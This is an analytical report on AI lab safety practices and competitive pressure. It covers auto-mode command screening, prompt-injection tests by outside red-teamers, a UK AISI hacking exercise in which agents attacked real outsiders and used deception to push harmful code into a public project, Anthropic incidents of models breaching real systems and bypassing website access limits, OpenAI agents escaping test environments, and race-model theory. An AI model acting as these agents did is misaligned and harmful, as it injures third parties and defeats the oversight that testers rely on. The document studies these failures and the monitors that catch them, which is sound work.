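Outside testers also looked for weaknesses. Apollo Research, which later had three days with GPT-6 Astra, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the screening, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read while working. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with screening on. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with screening off,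 so that result is mostly due to the models rather than the screening.

Screening made a bigger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% when OpenAI's automatic reviewer was on. Anthropic commissioned the comparison. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer, so the gap between the companies may have changed.

### Faster and safer than what?

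Auto mode saves time. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Users at businesses that adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. The 25% figure doesn't come from an experiment, and early adopters may be more productive anyway.

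Speed and safety both improved here, compared with what most users were doing before. The prompts gave users so little protection that a decent automatic check could beat them and save time as well. As with Grant's timed trial in Lion, someone tested whether speed and safety conflicted rather than assuming they did. Anthropic also published its first error rates while auto mode was still optional, and did not make it the default for new sessions on most individual and team subscriptions until 14 August 2026.

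Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for a user who reads every prompt carefully, and advises against using it to replace careful review of critical systems. Its customers seem to agree. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, still checks each action by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews anything the agent will send to another team. Because Anthropic picked these customers to promote the product, the exceptions they make are more informative than their praise.

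Evidence from real use supports the study's finding. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the study's because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

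The remaining risk also depends on what people now let agents do. In the testers' study, people let through 910 dangerous commands and the screening model let through 116. An agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for the model to let through as many as people did. Longer runs without supervision could use up some of that margin. Broader access increases the harm each miss can do, so an error rate that is tolerable when an agent works on a folder of code may not be tolerable when it can reach larger systems. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that such access is now routine. In one internal session, auto mode stopped an agent whose deletions would have ended training work on hundreds of processors.

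Running auto mode in an isolated environment reduces the damage that an action can do if the screening misses it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended this setup when the feature launched.

### The institute's test in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a security alert at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) flagged data leaving one of its test systems. The institute had been running a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with seven models and 122 runs. In ten of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent acted outside the exercise against real people and organisations. Nine of the ten involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, the agent used deception to try to get harmful code into a publicly used software project. One of the project's maintainers rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

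The institute had left the internet connection open on purpose, partly so that the agents could download tools, so they did not break out of anything. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It wanted to know the most help these models could give a capable attacker, who would have the internet and might find a way around the filters. Testing with the safeguards on could have made the models look less dangerous than they were. That was a good reason to remove them, and the institute's account gives no sign that it was trying to save time.

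But it had put too little in their place. It already used finer network controls in its other evaluations, but not in these exercises. No system monitored the runs as they happened, and the agents weren't told to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the task led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules, although agents also overstepped when the task was set up correctly.

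The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and it admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". The models improved faster than the institute reviewed its rules. This differs from normalisation of deviance, Diane Vaughan's term for a group coming to accept departures from a safety standard, because the institute was following its standard when it allowed open access.

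In October AISI (2026) published a second inquiry, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, into why the model had behaved as it did. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes the experiments behind it, which recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for unsound reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. An extra line of instructions would therefore have been a weak safeguard, and AISI now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

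The institute correctly stresses that the public can't get these models in the configurations it tested, but some customers have access to versions closer to those configurations. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation for defensive security work, without the filters built into its widely available sister model, Fable 5.

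### Anthropic's own tests

Two days after the institute's alert, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three earlier incidents during hacking tests. In these cases the internet access was unintended. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the test environment connected, although Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic had also run the models without their usual filters against hacking, as is standard in such tests, so it was relying on network isolation that was not in place.

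Haste did affect the search for these incidents. Anthropic had about 141,000 records of test runs to examine and wanted to disclose its findings quickly, so it had AI agents do the search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of records. In August, while assembling material for METR, the company came across these records and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

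Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases on 9 October. Claude had worked around access limits on real websites, exploited a basic software flaw, and submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't easily check its view of the effects. There is no public evidence that a deadline or a competitor's launch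 contributed to any of these cases.

### Detection and the cost of the response

The institute caught its incident much sooner than Anthropic caught its January one, which Anthropic found only by going back through old records. The institute's agents began their activity on 25 July, the alert came on the 28th, and within about an hour staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. This was partly luck, because the alert came from general security monitoring that detected an unusual kind of traffic. An agent that used an ordinary connection might have gone on for longer.

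Neither organisation has said how much its response cost, but both gave up testing time or realism. The institute halted all related evaluations and cut off internal access to its most capable models. When iTnews published its report, the institute had scanned about 40,000 past test records, containing nearly four million messages. It no longer gives agents internet access by default in hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents a repeat but makes it harder to learn how an agent would behave on the real internet.

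Anthropic also released the next model in the series, Mythos 5.1, a few weeks after the incident without submitting it to the institute for testing. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that the company had never bypassed the institute before. The timing alone doesn't show that the incident was the reason.

The most useful fix probably takes little time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check that watches tests as they run. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the check blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic was already screening programmers' commands in much the same way before the July disclosures, but it apparently had no equivalent for tests in which it had turned other safeguards off. The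 need to work fast can hardly explain that gap, since such a check doesn't make anyone wait. More likely, the testers believed the environment was sealed and saw nothing to guard against.

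## Why competition may weaken safeguards, and the remedies tried

Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause partly because of its rivals, but leaving a hacking test unwatched saved no time. Race models explain such lapses by assuming that competitors knowingly give up safety in order to win. Diane Vaughan's idea of normalisation of deviance is that a group slowly stops noticing that its standards have slipped, which can happen without any competitor.

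### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

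A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more when µ is large, because dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score and so seldom changes the result.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth se to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

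s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. If all the capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, and its safety is s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second-strongest team, with the same maximum.

In an example with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1. If neither capability is known to either team, both choose a safety level of s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, and there is no risk. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses 1.5/2 = 0.75 and wins with a 25% chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team chooses a safety level equal to its lead, 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

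The weaker team pushes the stronger one to cut safety, even without winning. A rival's success is as bad for the weaker team as a disaster, so it has nothing to lose and would drop every precaution to score 1.1. The stronger team must cut its own safety to 0.4 to match that score.

Information can also make a race safer. If the weaker team's capability were 0.4, the stronger team could choose complete safety and still win, but only if it knew how far ahead it was. Close races are more common, though. In three quarters of cases with these settings, the lead is less than 1. Averaged over all possible pairs, the chance of disaster is zero if teams know nothing about capabilities, one in three if they know only their own, and five in twelve if everything is public.

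The same formulas give these results for other settings:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Disaster risk, nothing known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The last row is an exception to the warning about information. When skill matters little and enmity is moderate, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

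The race also leaves the teams themselves worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model to profit sharing, gives a formula for a team's expected payoff. In the two-team example with public capabilities, that payoff is 0.29. If both teams could bind themselves to complete safety, each would expect 0.5, so both would gain from an agreement that each could trust the other to keep.

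### Models in which rivals hold back

In the 2013 model, the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their version, a state whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−md))

where m is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a lead brings victory. A lead of 0.4 wins 60% of the time if m is 1, and 98% of the time if m is 10. They find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety does less to beat a close rival, while a state that learns it is far ahead or far behind can still relax. They expect high decisiveness when a technology is an iteration of an existing one. That describes many new AI models, so the original warning may still apply to them.

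*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each speed up or pause at any time and can see what the other does. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk rises as the gap widens. The firms race if this risk is low. If it is high, they hold back without any government telling them to, because each knows that racing would endanger its own future. At levels of risk in between, either outcome is possible.

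The simplest version, which assumes a constant risk whenever capability is ahead of safety, shows roughly what counts as high. Two firms that are level earn more by pacing forever than by racing forever if the yearly risk exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety research as a share of full racing speed and α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow when both race. If profits would grow by 10% a year and safety research moves at half speed, the risk has to exceed 5% a year. A 1% yearly risk of catastrophe would therefore not restrain these two firms, though most people would find it intolerable.

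Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The apparent conflict with Armstrong and colleagues arises because their teams choose only once and can't react to each other. Learning a rival's strength before a single decision can lead a team to gamble, whereas firms that watch each other's conduct over time can respond to restraint with restraint. Fudenberg (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, similarly finds that slower information about rivals pushes development further, and that when trust is low the race is certain to end in disaster.

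*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5, but unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind.

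This evidence is only suggestive. Both predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and neither did a player's general taste for risk. The researchers found the results about rivals when they explored the data later, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The setback also hit only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

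### How a departure becomes normal

The sociologist Vaughan developed her idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on a cold morning in January 1986. Rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of the booster rockets, and all seven astronauts died. Engineers had known for years that the seals were not working as designed.

Normalisation of deviance begins when something behaves outside its expected limits. The people responsible investigate, find a reason to consider the risk acceptable and carry on. When nothing terrible happens, they seem to have been right, and they come to expect the abnormal result. They then compare a slightly worse result with the new normal instead of the original standard. Nobody has to break a rule or act in bad faith. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how, because NASA trusted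 its backup seal, a ban on launches below 53°F became a vague statement that "lower temperatures are in the direction of badness".

A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. A system that fails on average once in 50 uses has a 62% chance of getting through 24 uses without a failure. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2016) quotes an explanation that insiders miss this because they have grown used to a practice that outsiders can still see is deviant.

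Johann Rehberger has applied the idea to AI in an essay on prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that an AI model will read. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), introducing the essay, wondered whether anyone would care about the problem before a headline-grabbing case caused real economic harm. Companies that deploy vulnerable agents and suffer no attack may come to treat the vulnerability as acceptable, although attackers may not have tried yet.

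### Testing the two theories on the cases

If the race model is right, safeguards should weaken when a rival is close, and insiders should be able to explain what they gave up and why. They should also want to restore the safeguards if everyone else does. If the cause is drift, safeguards should keep weakening even without a rival, and faster after a quiet period, and insiders should be surprised when someone points it out.

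Anthropic's change of policy fits the race model well, since the company named its competitors as a reason. OpenAI's clause about rivals does too.

Stokers took matches into Lion's magazine, and a year after Jutland there were vegetable peelings in Collingwood's magazines. Vaughan's account fits these lapses much better, since neither made a gun fire faster.

In 2024, OpenAI's preparedness team had one week to test GPT-4o and didn't want to repeat that schedule. By April 2025, some testers had less than a week with o3, and the company defended its shorter schedules as efficient. Competition could have caused the first cut, and an uneventful launch could then have made the next one look ordinary. The public evidence doesn't show whether this happened or whether competitive pressure simply increased, as several testers described.

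Neither theory explains the turret officers who opposed Grant's rules. The race model assumes that competitors know how much time a precaution takes, but nobody in Lion had measured it until Grant did. The UK AI Security Institute's open internet access doesn't fit either theory, since there was no sign of haste and no slipping standard.

In August 2026, OpenAI decided to pause some training and accept slower work for the sake of monitoring. The 2013 model does not easily explain this decision, because OpenAI's rivals had not slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh's model explains it better, since firms in that model hold back when the danger to themselves looks high enough. The decision would also fit a company that had grown used to a risk until an accident reminded it of the danger.

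### Can customers and slow adoption protect people?

Competition can reward safety if customers pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to an AI model to firms that build products on it. Those firms bear costs when the model misbehaves, so they will pay more for a safer one, and the provider invests in safety so it can charge more. Competition among the firms generally increases that investment. However, this competition is among the provider's customers rather than among labs racing to release the best model.

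There is some sign of such pressure in practice. After rivals' employees publicly criticised xAI for launching Grok 4 without a safety report, the company published reports for two later models on the day of their release. Anthropic's auto mode also shows that a company can sell a product as both faster and safer. But customers do not always favour safer products. Users in OpenAI's trial liked a flattering version of GPT-4o, and their approval helped persuade the company to release it.

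Customers also have little reason to pay to protect strangers. The software maintainer who received harmful code during the UK institute's test had bought nothing from Anthropic. Legal liability could help by making a company pay for harm to people like him, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint becomes easier if firms bear some of society's losses. Liability works best for harm that a court can trace and a company can afford to compensate. If a catastrophe killed thousands of people, the claims could exceed the company's assets.

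The chance of getting caught also affects whether teams skip precautions. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), teams share a market in proportion to their speed, but a team that skips precautions earns nothing in any round in which others find out. If there are two teams and the unsafe one works 1.5 times as fast as the other, it takes 60% of the market when nobody notices. Leaving aside the cost of precautions, a one-in-six chance of discovery cancels that advantage for the round, because each team then expects half the market. The unsafe team might still skip precautions to win a large final prize.

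*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, offers a different reassurance. It separates inventing AI methods, turning them into products and spreading those products through the economy, and argues that each stage has its own speed limit. If so, companies and governments will have time to notice and correct problems. This is plausible for harms that depend on wide use, such as bad advice in hospitals. Slow adoption offers less protection against accidents inside a lab, which can happen before customers have the product. In 2026, a model that OpenAI had not yet released broke into Hugging Face.

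### Asking to be slowed down

In 2026 people inside the labs increasingly asked for outside restraints on the labs. In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed regulating frontier models as the US regulates aircraft, with required technical testing. He wanted the government to be able to block dangerous releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In July senior employees of several labs signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

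By September some AI researchers were speaking more bluntly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

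On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the labs had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea within nine hours. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development.

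Amodei limited his own proposal, saying that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals, chiefly Chinese ones, or those rivals would overtake them. This is close to the formula s = Δ/e, in which the leader's safety (s) is its lead (Δ) divided by enmity (e). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected any pause, saying that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters." In the model's terms, he put enmity near its maximum.

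The case for an international pause depends partly on whether he is right about that. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets the winner's advantage vary and assumes racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If losing the race is bad but much better than an uncontrolled AI, two self-interested countries may both prefer a moratorium.

Critics doubted the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial racing was dangerous but asked whether the industry should regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning and preparing to go public. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current positions would benefit the leading company. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked in several states to weaken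 or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

These objections don't show that the executives were insincere. A company that fears both a disaster and its rivals has good reason to keep racing while asking for a rule that binds everyone. Opposition to mandatory audits is harder to explain this way, because the audits would bind rivals too.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord with him that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The terms were to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves", as summarised in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety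 Promises*.

### The lawsuit over slowing down together

Six days after the executives endorsed a slower pace, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have required, which would make the subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The plaintiffs want to represent other subscribers across the country.

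They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. They object to private agreements between rivals, and they argue that a competitive market leaves room for responsibility. In the race model, by contrast, competition can weaken safeguards. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams build trust, agree on common aims or even merge, but antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from doing some of these things.

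Amodei had foreseen the difficulty, and his essay asked the government to mediate talks between labs or at least issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin the work.

The reported evidence of an agreement is thin, consisting largely of public statements. Berkowitz observed at the time that the companies had yet to agree on what "slow" meant. The suit could still make their lawyers cautious about detailed talks. The companies might avoid the need for such talks by acting like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each decides for itself whether to hold back after seeing what the other is doing. That would require reliable information about what goes on inside a rival lab.

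### Assessors inside the labs

Outside assessors could supply some of that information. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR employees access like that of its own staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares these arrangements with the September remedies.

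| Remedy | Who can inspect | Who can publish | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' call for a slower pace | No one new | Each company, about itself | Each company |
| Antitrust suit | Possibly the plaintiffs' lawyers, if the case goes far enough | The court, in its rulings | No one; the suit opposes a joint slowdown |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Six METR employees | METR; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | Anthropic |
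| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Four organisations, each within an agreed scope | Each assessor; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | OpenAI |

The right to publish is an improvement. In June, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to release its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The new access also isn't tied to a single launch, so a short testing window matters less. The agreed scope matters at OpenAI because an assessor may never see a problem outside it. Anthropic's other evaluators still have less access and more limited rights to publish.

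Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners represent a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices. METR can warn the company and then the public, but it has no known power to hold back a model.

Assessors' reports could also affect how careful labs are. Reporting that two labs are almost level could encourage both to take fewer precautions, as in the 2013 model, while reporting that a rival is keeping its safeguards in place could make it easier for a lab to show restraint. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is well placed to compare their precautions, if its agreements allow that.

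Vaughan's theory gives another reason to want outsiders inside labs, because they may notice what the staff have stopped seeing. Grant, for example, was new to Lion when he found stokers with cigarettes in a magazine. But assessors who spend years inside a lab may also get used to its habits, so it would make sense to replace some of them regularly.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that the law require this kind of access. His principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through one by one in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and a speed limit to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Amodei writes that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. OpenAI has shown some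 willingness. According to Fortune, it paused training for a second time in September, after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment.
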